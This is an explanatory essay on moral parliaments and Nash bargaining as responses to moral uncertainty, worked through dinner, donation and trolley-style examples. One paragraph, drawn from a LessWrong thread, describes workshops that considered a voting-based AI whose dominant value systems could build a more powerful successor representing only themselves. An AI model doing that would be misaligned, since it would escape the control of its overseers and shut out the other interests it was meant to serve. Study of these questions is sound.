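# Moral parliaments and bargaining between conflicting values

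## The problem of acting when moral views conflict

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which delegates, each representing a moral theory or a person, bargain and vote on what to do. Philosophers use the idea to think about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right rather than about the facts. Catholic theologians argued over how to act under such uncertainty in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Strict Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small chance of being wrong, while Jesuits were more permissive. Philosophers then mostly left the subject alone until the late twentieth century. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) still counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

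*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a donor, Jane, who means to give away her life savings. She could give to a fertility charity, which would use the money to bring two more children into the world, or to a contraception charity, which would use it to prevent two pregnancies. Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Each theory gives her strong reason to fund one charity and equally strong reason not to fund the other. If she splits the money between them, the two gifts cancel out and she might as well have wasted the money. A third charity hands out bed nets against malaria. Each theory ranks the bed nets above doing nothing but below its own preferred charity.

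Much the same practical problem arises if, instead of Jane, a convinced utilitarian and a convinced anti-natalist each hold half the money. If each gives to the charity they think best, the gifts cancel out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, likewise compare a person in doubt to a divided group, because parts of the person conflict but only the person as a whole can act. The parallel is limited, though, because Jane's degrees of belief determine how much weight each theory should get, whereas two people who disagree have no shared set of beliefs to fix their weights.

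Some philosophers deny that Jane's doubts matter. They think that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* attributes versions of this view to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden. Harman argues that if moral beliefs could change what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't one. Against this view, MacAskill and colleagues imagine a diner who would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally. She leans towards thinking that animal welfare has no moral value but isn't sure. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake of some kind, even if animals turn out not to matter. That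 seems enough to show that moral doubt can bear on a choice. Denying that it can doesn't help the two donors anyway, since neither of them is in doubt.

### The terms of the problem

*Credence* is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that someone has in a theory. Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is 0.5.

*Choiceworthiness* is how good an option is according to a theory, expressed as a number on that theory's own scale. Total utilitarianism might score the fertility charity at 10, the bed nets at 6, doing nothing at 0 and the contraception charity at −10. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change the theory. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores have meaning. In this example, the gap between doing nothing and the bed nets is one and a half times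 the gap between the bed nets and the fertility charity. Some theories don't provide even these relative sizes. Kant's ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the moral law and those that violate it, and gives no basis for claiming that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

An *intertheoretic comparison* compares how much is at stake in a choice according to different moral theories. Suppose that killing one person would save five. Under utilitarianism, refusing to kill means a net loss of four lives. Under a theory with an absolute ban on killing, going ahead breaks that ban. An intertheoretic comparison would have to establish which is more serious. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens the difficulty to finding an exchange rate between currencies. Moral theories typically don't include one, and the obvious rates can give bad results. If one unit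 of total wellbeing is treated as equal to one unit of average wellbeing, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices, because a single act can add a good deal to the total while hardly changing the average.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The two donors make a Pareto improvement if they stop cancelling each other out and both fund bed nets.

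The *disagreement point* is what each party is assumed to get if there is no deal. For the two donors, it is naturally the pair of cancelled gifts, worth 0 to each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a deal is eligible only if it leaves every party at least as well off as the disagreement point, and that a party with little to gain from a deal has more bargaining power. They add that when the parties are moral theories in one person's mind, there is no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. Someone therefore has to choose the disagreement point, and the choice affects the result.

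### Following the favourite theory

The simplest response to moral uncertainty is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson notes that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what the label requires. The rule also avoids intertheoretic comparisons, since only one theory determines what to do.

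The rule of following the theory one has most credence in gives results that depend on how theories are counted. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own good. Utilitarianism comes in many versions, and this person finds ten of them equally plausible, which leaves 9% for each and makes egoism the favourite. The rule can therefore require an act that is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism, and so one that the person is 90% sure is wrong.

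Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had earlier proposed counting two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. This makes the counting definite, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes the result worse. In their example, Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she splits her credence among 98 versions at 1% each, with the remaining 2% on utilitarianism. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution in the case before her, but under the rule she should follow utilitarianism, because she has more credence in it than in any single version of prioritarianism.

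Gustafsson replies that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and the rule can use it. If they don't, the objection amounts to the principle that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, which has problems of its own. This reply is fair, but it leaves the grouping principle unspecified. Gustafsson still gave up the rule, though for a different reason.

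You might have equal credence in theories A and B and know that a strong new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a partisan option, which scores 5 on the newly supported theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. The favourite-theory rule picks the partisan option whichever theory the argument supports. Before the argument appears, if A is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support A, so the rule's expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising scores 4. The calculation is the same if B is true, so the rule commits you to a plan that is worse according to both theories.

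The result holds for any shift in credence smaller than a quarter, and it doesn't require comparing values across theories, since each sum uses only one theory's scale. The link between the news and the available choice is a bit contrived, but Gustafsson also gives a longer case without that link. If delegates for A and B could meet before the news came out, they would both agree to take the compromise every time.

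### Choosing the option most likely to be permissible

The rule known as My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by comparing options instead of theories. A person following it chooses the option most likely to be permissible, adding up their credence in every theory that permits it. If ten versions of utilitarianism share 90% of their credence and all permit the same act, those versions add 90% to the act's total, however finely one divides utilitarianism.

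Newberry and Ord use a dinner order to show that the two rules can lead to different choices. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has some credence in three forms of utilitarianism, which differ over whose welfare counts, and some in a flat prohibition on eating pork.

| | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
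|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

Her favourite theory is the human-centred one, so the favourite-theory rule selects the pork pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong. The favourite-option rule selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry.

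The table leaves out how wrong each dish would be. If only humans count, Kira loses a little pleasure by ordering the curry. If animals count, the pie and perhaps the clams involve the mistreatment and slaughter of beings that matter morally. The favourite-option rule ignores this difference in stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker case, in which an act would slightly benefit one human but do massive harm to the members of some animal species. If the person choosing has 49% credence that those animals have moral standing, both simple rules imply that they should go ahead.

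A defender can reply that "more at stake" is an intertheoretic comparison, and that nobody has shown such comparisons to make sense. That reply works against some examples but is weaker against one from MacAskill and colleagues. Susan, a doctor, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters, and she must choose between three treatments. The first is permissible if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. Both simple rules exclude the third treatment, since neither theory permits it, and allow either of the others. Yet on each theory's own scale, the third treatment is far better than a coin toss between the other two. This judgment doesn't require comparing the stakes across theories.

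The favourite-option rule can also rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Someone who follows it through a series of choices can end up with a result that is certainly worse than one they could have had.

### Bostrom's parliament

The obvious fix is to weight each theory's choiceworthiness scores by its credence and add them up, but that requires the intertheoretic comparisons that the simple rules were designed to avoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another approach in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord, then his colleague at Oxford. Bostrom first published it in January 2009, as an informal sketch in the blog post *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009).

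In the moral parliament approach, a person lists the mutually exclusive moral theories they find possible and assigns each a probability. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom added a rule, now known as proportional chances voting, that delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. This stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else.

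In his illustration, egoism holds 90% of the seats and total utilitarianism holds 10%. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, where the utilitarians give up their influence in exchange for concessions on the few issues they consider most important. As a result, the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Under the favourite-theory rule, the same person would act on egoism alone.

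The sketch handles the counting problem because, as Newberry and Ord observe, it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or nine delegates represent each of ten versions that agree on the matter at hand. It also takes account of how much is at stake without needing an exchange rate between theories. A utilitarian delegate who trades away a minor vote to win a major one needs to know only which of the two matters more on the utilitarian scale. This works only when delegates have something to trade. If the parliament meets over a single choice between two options, a small delegation has little to offer and can at best hope that someone thinks of a compromise.

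Bostrom called the parliament "a kind of metaphor" and "a bit under-determined", said he didn't think it was exactly correct, and asked his readers for something better. His caution was warranted, because the sketch doesn't determine what the parliament would decide in most cases. When Newberry and Ord wrote the idea up formally twelve years later, they still regarded it as a family of possible solutions.

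Any proposal of this kind has to specify whether seats in the parliament go to whole theories, single moral considerations or actual people. It also has to specify how much weight each gets, which is easy for one person with definite credences and much harder for a group. It needs a disagreement point, and candidates include doing nothing, a lottery in which each side might get its way entirely, and the worst result available for everyone. Finally, it needs a decision procedure that determines who puts options on the agenda, how many choices the delegates consider at once, and whether the outcome comes from a majority vote, a lottery or a formula for dividing the gains.

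## A parliament whose delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide

Newberry and Ord turned Bostrom's sketch into a procedure that someone could try to follow. Each moral theory still gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the simplest case, there is one delegate for each percentage point, for a total of 100. A person whose credences include fractions of a percent can use a larger parliament to avoid fractional delegates. There are no elections or terms of office. The parliament meets whenever the person faces a choice that their moral doubts bear on, with the seats and available options already set.

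The delegates receive the choice as a motion and bargain before voting. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose an option nobody had considered, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option on each motion. Under proportional chances voting, the delegates expect a lottery weighted by the votes to decide, but no lottery takes place, and the person chooses the option with the most votes.

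Bostrom introduced this pretence because a real lottery would occasionally select an option that almost everyone had rejected. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the deception, but imaginary delegates know only what the person imagining them tells them.

### What the believed lottery does

Suppose one theory has 51 delegates and another has 49. Each theory's favourite option scores 100 on its own scale and 0 on the other's, and a compromise scores 80 on both. Under an ordinary majority vote, the 51 would win and have no reason to negotiate. If the delegates believe a lottery will decide, the larger group expects a score of only 51 without a deal and the smaller group expects 49, so both gain by agreeing on the compromise.

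The larger a delegation is, the better a compromise has to be before its members will accept it. A side with 90 delegates already expects a score of 90 from the lottery, so it would refuse to move all its votes to an option that scores 80. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built an online simulator of moral parliaments, and its survey of methods, *Metanormative Methods*, gives a rule of thumb that a compromise must be at least half as good as each side's favourite. That figure is right for two equal sides when neither gains or loses from the other's favourite. The threshold is lower when the favourites cancel each other out, as Jane's fertility and contraception charities do.

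The lottery doesn't produce compromises by itself. In the example with 51 and 49 delegates, one delegate who switches from a favourite to the compromise shifts one percentage point of probability. The delegate's own side loses 0.2 points and the other side gains 0.8. Everyone gains if all the delegates switch, but each side would prefer that only the other side did. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, make the same point about drawing one ballot at random. That method gives every group power in proportion to its size, but voters have no reason to mark a compromise, even if it is everyone's second choice.

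Heitzig and Simmons solve this by letting each person's vote depend on how others vote. In one of their methods, a voter who rates an option at 13 out of 100 approves it only if fewer than 13% of voters withhold approval. Support then moves to a compromise only if enough people move together. In simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions, their methods produced about as much total welfare as common voting rules. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, delegates have to coordinate their support through bargaining, so they must be able to make binding deals.

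The pretence also causes a problem, because delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to concentrate their votes. Suppose eight theories have 11 delegates each. Each theory has a different favourite among eight similar options, and all eight theories regard a ninth option as a disaster. The other 12 delegates support the ninth option. In a lottery, moving votes among the eight good options would leave the ninth with a 12% chance, so the 88 delegates stick with their favourites. The ninth option then wins the actual count by 12 votes to 11, whereas a genuine lottery would have avoided it 88% of the time.

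A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested eliminating options in rounds, with the delegates believing in each round that it is the only vote. That would prevent the disaster here, but the delegates would have to forget each round as soon as it ended.

### Kira's dinner in numbers

Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her moral parliament has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the most plausible result, though they acknowledge that the example isn't detailed enough for a formal verdict. Everyone except the Human Welfare delegates has reason to argue against the pie, the Animal Welfare delegates have reason to argue against the linguine, and nobody objects strongly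 to the curry.

That last claim is doubtful. Human Welfare, the largest delegation, ranks the curry last, because Kira enjoys the pie most and the curry least, and her enjoyment is nearly all that is at stake for Human Welfare. Calling its objection weak requires comparing it either with other theories' objections or with other decisions that matter more to Human Welfare. But the parliament is supposed to work without comparisons between theories, and in a single vote on dinner there are no other decisions to compare.

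We can test the result with some invented scores. Each theory's best dish gets 100 and its worst gets 0, and scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Delegation | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (40) | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Vertebrate Welfare (30) | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Animal Welfare (10) | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| No Pork (20) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If nobody bargains and the No Pork delegates split evenly between the two dishes they accept, the pie gets 40 votes, the linguine 40 and the curry 20. The Human Welfare delegates then expect 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 60 on their own scale, but would get 0 if they agreed to the curry. If this lottery were the disagreement point in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model, the curry would also be ineligible, because no party in that model accepts less than it would get without a deal.

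The linguine has a better chance. Ten No Pork delegates who were going to vote for the curry lose nothing by switching to the linguine, and their switch gives Human Welfare 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. In return, eight Human Welfare delegates can switch from the pie to the linguine, which loses Human Welfare 0.08 × 50 = 4 points. Both delegations gain, and the count becomes 58 for the linguine, 32 for the pie and 10 for the curry.

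If Kira liked linguine almost as much as the pie, so that it scored 90 for Human Welfare, all 40 of those delegates would be willing to move. If she liked it no better than the curry, they would have nothing to gain from the swap. The No Pork delegates might then all vote for the curry, and the pie would win with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes, even though 60 delegates rank it last.

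The deal for linguine also gives Human Welfare less than its delegates expected. They expected 60 without a deal and thought the deal raised this to 61. Because the option with the most votes wins outright, they get linguine for certain, which is worth 50 to them. They would have refused a deal that openly offered this outcome.

The curry can win if the parliament considers several decisions together. Suppose Kira must also decide whether to donate to medical research that uses mice. For Human Welfare the donation is worth 500 points, five times the gap between the pie and the curry. The Animal Welfare delegates think the harm to mice only slightly outweighs the benefit to patients, so they oppose the donation by just 20 points. They offer to cast their ten votes for the donation if all 40 Human Welfare delegates vote for the curry. Human Welfare gains 0.1 × 500 = 50 points from this trade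 and loses 0.4 × 100 = 40. Animal Welfare gains 40 and loses 2. With the No Pork delegates still evenly split, the curry beats the linguine by 60 votes to 40.

So the curry is a reasonable prediction if the parliament settles many of Kira's choices at once, but a poor one if it settles only her dinner. Even when the delegates bargain over both decisions, the curry isn't certain, because another delegation could ask Human Welfare to switch to linguine instead. Human Welfare would give up only half as much by doing so, and the procedure has no rule for which offer prevails.

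### The case for the parliament

The strongest argument for the approach is that a theory's power depends only on its number of seats, so the person deciding doesn't need a common scale for comparing values across theories.

This also limits *fanaticism*, which means letting a theory with tiny credence decide because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone who weighted each theory's scores by credence and added them up might have to arrange their whole life around not killing insects, despite thinking the theory almost certainly false. In a parliament, a theory with 1% credence gets one delegate in a hundred. That delegate can give up other votes to gain influence over a few decisions about insects, but can't get more votes by claiming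 that more is at stake.

A drawback of this approach is that the size of the stakes can have no effect on the outcome when there is only one decision. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes a case with two options, A and B. One theory rates A as vastly worse than B, and a slightly more probable theory rates A as barely better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. The contributor who raised the case thought this a bad result and didn't want to simply exclude such cases, since someone might face an important decision on their deathbed. Another contributor proposed that delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up. A delegation could then give up influence over decisions it considers minor in return for more influence over those it considers major.

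Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than adding up choiceworthiness. Suppose option A scores 10 on theory T1 and 1 on theory T2, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 6 on both. Adding up the weighted scores selects the compromise only if T1's weight is between roughly 44% and 56%. (The weight combines the person's credence with an exchange rate between the two scales.) If the compromise scored 5 on both, no weight would select it, because at least one of A and B would always total 5.5 or more.

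Now suppose T1 has 70 delegates and T2 has 30. All 30 T2 delegates agree to switch from B to the compromise if 30 T1 delegates switch to it from A. Each theory loses 0.04 points when one of its own delegates switches and gains 0.05 when one of the other's does, so both gain from every one-for-one swap. The compromise wins by 60 votes to 40. With such swaps, it wins whenever the smaller side has more than a quarter of the seats, a much wider range than 44% to 56%.

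Newberry and Ord suggest that some versions of the parliament could also reach a compromise that scores only 5 on both theories. Their preferred version wouldn't if delegates maximise their expected scores, because each side would then lose 5 and gain 4 from each swap. The compromise that scores 6 leaves the larger side worse off, since T1's delegates expected 7.3 without a deal, just as Human Welfare ended up with less than it had bargained for. People who think an act should be at least tolerable on every theory they take seriously will accept that, but those who think a 70% credence should count for more will not.

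The parliament is also a way to compare other rules. Following the favourite theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible resembles approval voting, where delegates can vote for as many options as they like. Adding up choiceworthiness resembles a vote in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. On this view, Bostrom's idea adds bargaining, since the two voting rules match the older approaches only if delegates vote honestly and make no deals.

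### Cyclical verdicts and the size of the agenda

A person might have equal credence in three theories. The first ranks A above B and B above C, the second ranks B above C and C above A, and the third ranks C above A and A above B. If the parliament considers two options at a time, two thirds of the delegates vote for A over B, two thirds for B over C, and two thirds for C over A. With only two options in each vote, the delegates have no compromise to bargain over. Someone who followed these verdicts might pay a small fee to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, and would then have C again but less money.

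Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. Their defence relies on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who showed that any approach to factual uncertainty either lets tiny chances of huge stakes dominate, is too timid about large gains, or gives verdicts that don't form a consistent ranking. Cycles may therefore be nearly unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. This is a good answer to a critic who also wants to avoid fanaticism, but it doesn't prevent the loss of the three fees.

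Voting on decisions one at a time can also produce a result that is worse by every theory's standards than an available alternative. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and each favors a different project that scores 10 on its own scale and −1 on each of the other two. In separate votes, every project fails two to one, so the outcome scores 0 on all three scales. If the delegates had voted on the projects as a package, all three would have passed, and the outcome would have scored 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 on each scale.

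The more decisions the delegates consider together, the fewer such losses there are. If a single session covered everything the person might ever do, the losses and the cycles would disappear, but nobody could work out what that session would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options. They admit that if the parliament is the right approach at all, it may in principle apply to every decision. Their advice is workable, but the result can still depend on which decisions the person groups together, as Kira's dinner shows.

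A parliament with a wide enough agenda could also vote on its own membership. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes two workshops in Boston whose participants considered an AI that combines several value systems by voting and can build a more powerful successor. Value systems with enough votes between them could build a successor that represents only themselves, and no voting rule the participants tried reliably prevented this. One reply was that delegates who believe in the lottery would have reason to agree in advance never to support such a motion, because it might exclude any of them. A delegation might still refuse to agree if it thought it could exclude its rivals first.

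### Bets on the size of the universe

If delegates can make deals that cover the future, they will also want to bet on facts that the person doesn't yet know. The writer Wei Dai has asked whether the person should honour bets that the delegates never made but would have made.

Suppose someone has equal credence in egoism and total utilitarianism, and thinks it equally likely that the universe is small or that it can support vastly more life. The stakes are the same in both cases for the egoist delegates, but might be a million times higher in the large universe for the utilitarian delegates. The utilitarians would therefore trade all 50 of their votes in the small universe for ten extra votes in the large one. The egoists would accept, because they would gain 50 votes in one case and lose only ten in the other.

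The person then learns that the universe is small. If the deal is binding, the egoists now control all 100 votes, so the person should stop caring about total wellbeing, even though they still think utilitarianism is as likely to be true as egoism.

In the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo, 2019), Wei Dai called this a central open problem for moral parliaments and moral uncertainty in general, and found it strange that philosophers had worked on it so little. Wei Dai's post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument for acting as if the delegates had made the deal, but adds that a total utilitarian may not accept it.

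Refusing to honour such deals forgoes gains that all the delegates expected, much as the delegates of the three theories did when they voted down each other's projects. But if the deals are honoured, what a person should do now depends on what they didn't know earlier. It also depends on when we imagine the parliament first met, since delegates who met after the discovery would have had nothing to bet on.

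The parliament could instead honour only the deals that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known what they know today. The utilitarians would never have sold their votes if they had known that the universe was small, so they keep all 50. But this rule cancels every bet once the result is known. The utilitarians couldn't collect their extra votes in a large universe either, so the delegates would have no reason to bet.

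Real people face a similar question about when to make deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that some agreements about how the world will go after artificial general intelligence arrives benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty, so they have to make them before they have had time for serious reflection. For example, people who tolerate risk could insure the wealth of people who don't. But people who sign an insurance contract have bound themselves, whereas someone torn between egoism and utilitarianism has promised nothing to either theory. That is a reason to give little weight to bets that one's theories might have made in the past, though it leaves open whether to start making such bets now.

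### Threats and the choice of rules

Real parliaments offer little guidance on how to fill these gaps, because they differ in almost every respect and political theorists haven't agreed on which kind is best. Every voting method also has at least one theoretical defect. Newberry and Ord concede that a full specification of the moral parliament might be about as hard to find as the ideal system of government, but they regard this as a challenge rather than a decisive objection. The challenge is serious because small changes to the rules can change the outcome. In Kira's case, any of the three dishes can win, depending on how the No Pork delegates vote when they have no preference and on which other decisions are open to trade.

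*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces a comment Bostrom made on his original post. In it, he said that he and Ord wanted to stipulate that the delegates don't engage in blackmail, but that they hadn't fully specified what this ruled out.

Kira's parliament shows why one is needed. The Vertebrate Welfare delegates barely care whether she eats linguine or curry. They could threaten to move all 30 of their votes to the curry unless 20 Human Welfare delegates switched from the pie to the linguine. If they carried out the threat, Vertebrate Welfare would lose 0.6 points and Human Welfare would lose 15. Human Welfare would lose only 10 by giving in, so its delegates would do better to comply if they believed the threat.

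This looks like blackmail, but the No Pork delegates' offer had much the same form. Ten of them would vote for the curry unless eight Human Welfare delegates moved to the linguine. It counted as a fair trade only on the assumption that those ten would have voted for the curry anyway, but their theory is indifferent between the two dishes and so doesn't support that assumption. A ban on blackmail therefore needs a baseline for how delegates would vote without deals. Rethink Priorities leaves open whether to allow extortion between moral views and how a formal rule could prevent it. Even a successful ban wouldn't stop delegates from gaining leverage by sincerely wanting something that others dread, since that requires no threat.

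One contributor to the LessWrong thread suspected that the problem was making the delegates intelligent at all, since clever negotiators will find tactics that no list of prohibitions covers. The contributor suggested replacing the delegates' judgment with a fixed algorithm for accepting deals.

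## Bargaining between moral theories by the Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash gave economists a formula for settling bargains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied it to moral uncertainty in a 2019 preprint. They keep the bargaining from Bostrom's parliament but drop the voting. Each moral theory becomes a single party to the bargain, and the formula determines the deal, so nobody has to guess what delegates would agree to.

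### The formula

The Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where n is the number of theories in which the person has some credence. For theory number i, uᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory's own scale, dᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the disagreement point on the same scale, and pᵢ is the person's credence in the theory. Each bracket is therefore one theory's gain from the deal. Options that would leave any theory below its disagreement point are ineligible.

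The options include lotteries, and a theory's score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A theory that ranks lotteries in some other way, for example by their worst possible result, doesn't fit the model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit this is awkward, since a person might have some credence in such a theory.

Because the rule multiplies gains, it favours deals that spread them evenly. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare a deal that gives two equally weighted theories gains of 4 each with a deal that gives them 2 and 6. Both deals total 8, but the rule selects the even one because 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12.

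The formula needs no exchange rate between theories. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten would also multiply its gain from every option by ten, so the ranking of the options would stay the same. Splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change the ranking either. If someone divides 50% credence in utilitarianism between two copies at 20% and 30%, the copies contribute x^0.2 × x^0.3 for a gain of x, which equals the original x^0.5.

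Nash showed that the unweighted formula is the only rule that meets four conditions. Rescaling a party's scores shouldn't change the deal. No other available deal should be better for one party and no worse for the rest. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. Removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. Later economists added the exponents for parties of unequal weight, and showed that self-interested bargainers who take turns making offers would end up close to Nash's deal.

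The condition about removing options is disputable, because a party that loses its best option might reasonably expect less. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that drops this condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose theories S and T have equal credence, and the disagreement point is doing nothing, which scores 0 on both. Option X scores 1 on S and 0.5 on T, while option Y scores 0 on S and 1 on T. Nash's rule selects X with certainty. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery with a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of Y, which gives each theory two thirds of its maximum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this alternative but don't explore it.

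### What happens without a deal

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and don't settle on one. One is the worst outcome for each theory, so that dᵢ is the lowest score theory i gives to any available option. Different theories rank different options last, so there may be no single act that corresponds to this point. Another is the random-dictator baseline, a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory. A third is an option chosen independently of the theories' rankings, such as doing nothing.

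Their simplest example has three options. Option A scores 1 on theory T1 and 0 on T2, option B scores 0.7 on both, and option C scores 0 on T1 and 1 on T2. If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst score, 0, the rule selects B whenever the person's credence in T1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

These limits come from comparing B with a lottery that gives A with a small probability t and B otherwise. The lottery raises T1's score by 0.3t and lowers T2's by 0.7t, which are 3t/7 and t as fractions of their gains of 0.7 under B. The weighted product increases only if T1's fraction times its credence is larger than T2's fraction times its credence, so p × 3/7 must exceed 1 − p, which requires p to be above 0.7. By symmetry, a small chance of C helps only if p is below 0.3. At a credence of 0.8, the rule selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

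Other disagreement points give other results. Suppose credence in T1 is 0.6, and doing nothing would score 0.5 on T1 and 0 on T2.

| Disagreement point | Scores without a deal (T1, T2) | Option selected | Scores with the deal (T1, T2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome for each theory | 0, 0 | B for certain | 0.70, 0.70 |
| Random-dictator baseline | 0.6, 0.4 | 88% B, 12% A | 0.74, 0.61 |
| Doing nothing | 0.5, 0 | 67% B, 33% A | 0.80, 0.47 |

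T1 does best when the alternative to a deal is doing nothing, because doing nothing is tolerable according to T1 and as bad as possible according to T2. Under the random-dictator baseline, B wins outright only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. The person's moral views are the same in every row and don't determine which row to use.

Each candidate also has its own defect. If the baseline is each theory's worst outcome, adding a hopeless option can lower it for one theory and so change the deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a case about grant applications, though they can avoid the problem by ignoring options that are worse on some theory and better on none. The random-dictator baseline is unclear when a theory has two favourite options, as No Pork does in Kira's choice of dinner. The do-nothing baseline is sometimes the very option the theories disagree about.

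Greaves's lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* adopt the random-dictator baseline and apply it to a choice between two options. Someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable to refraining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. Any change to the lottery that is better according to one theory is worse according to the other, so no deal is possible, and the person should eat meat with 90% probability. Taking the worst outcome for each theory as the disagreement point gives the same answer. The probability does not depend on how serious the wrong would be, and the moral parliament is insensitive to stakes in the same way when it has only one decision to make.

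### Jenny's two choices

The strength of a theory's preferences starts to matter when theories bargain over several issues at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

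| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction prevention | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| Fund homeless support | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, each has two options and two equally weighted theories, so under the rule she flips a coin for each. The expected score is then 0 on both theories. There is a one in four chance that she will kill someone and also fund homeless support, an outcome that scores −9 on both theories.

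If she has the theories bargain over both issues together, the rule selects letting the two die and funding extinction prevention. This follows each theory's preference on the issue where its stakes are higher. It gives each theory a gain of 19 over its worst outcome of −10, while either theory's favourite option gives the other a gain of 0. The rule would select this compromise at any credence between 5% and 95%.

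The moral parliament's verdicts also depend on how a person groups decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds and count it against the Nash approach, because any grouping smaller than a whole life's decisions seems arbitrary. Adding up choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as every theory treats the decisions as separable, because the best combination is then the best answer to each.

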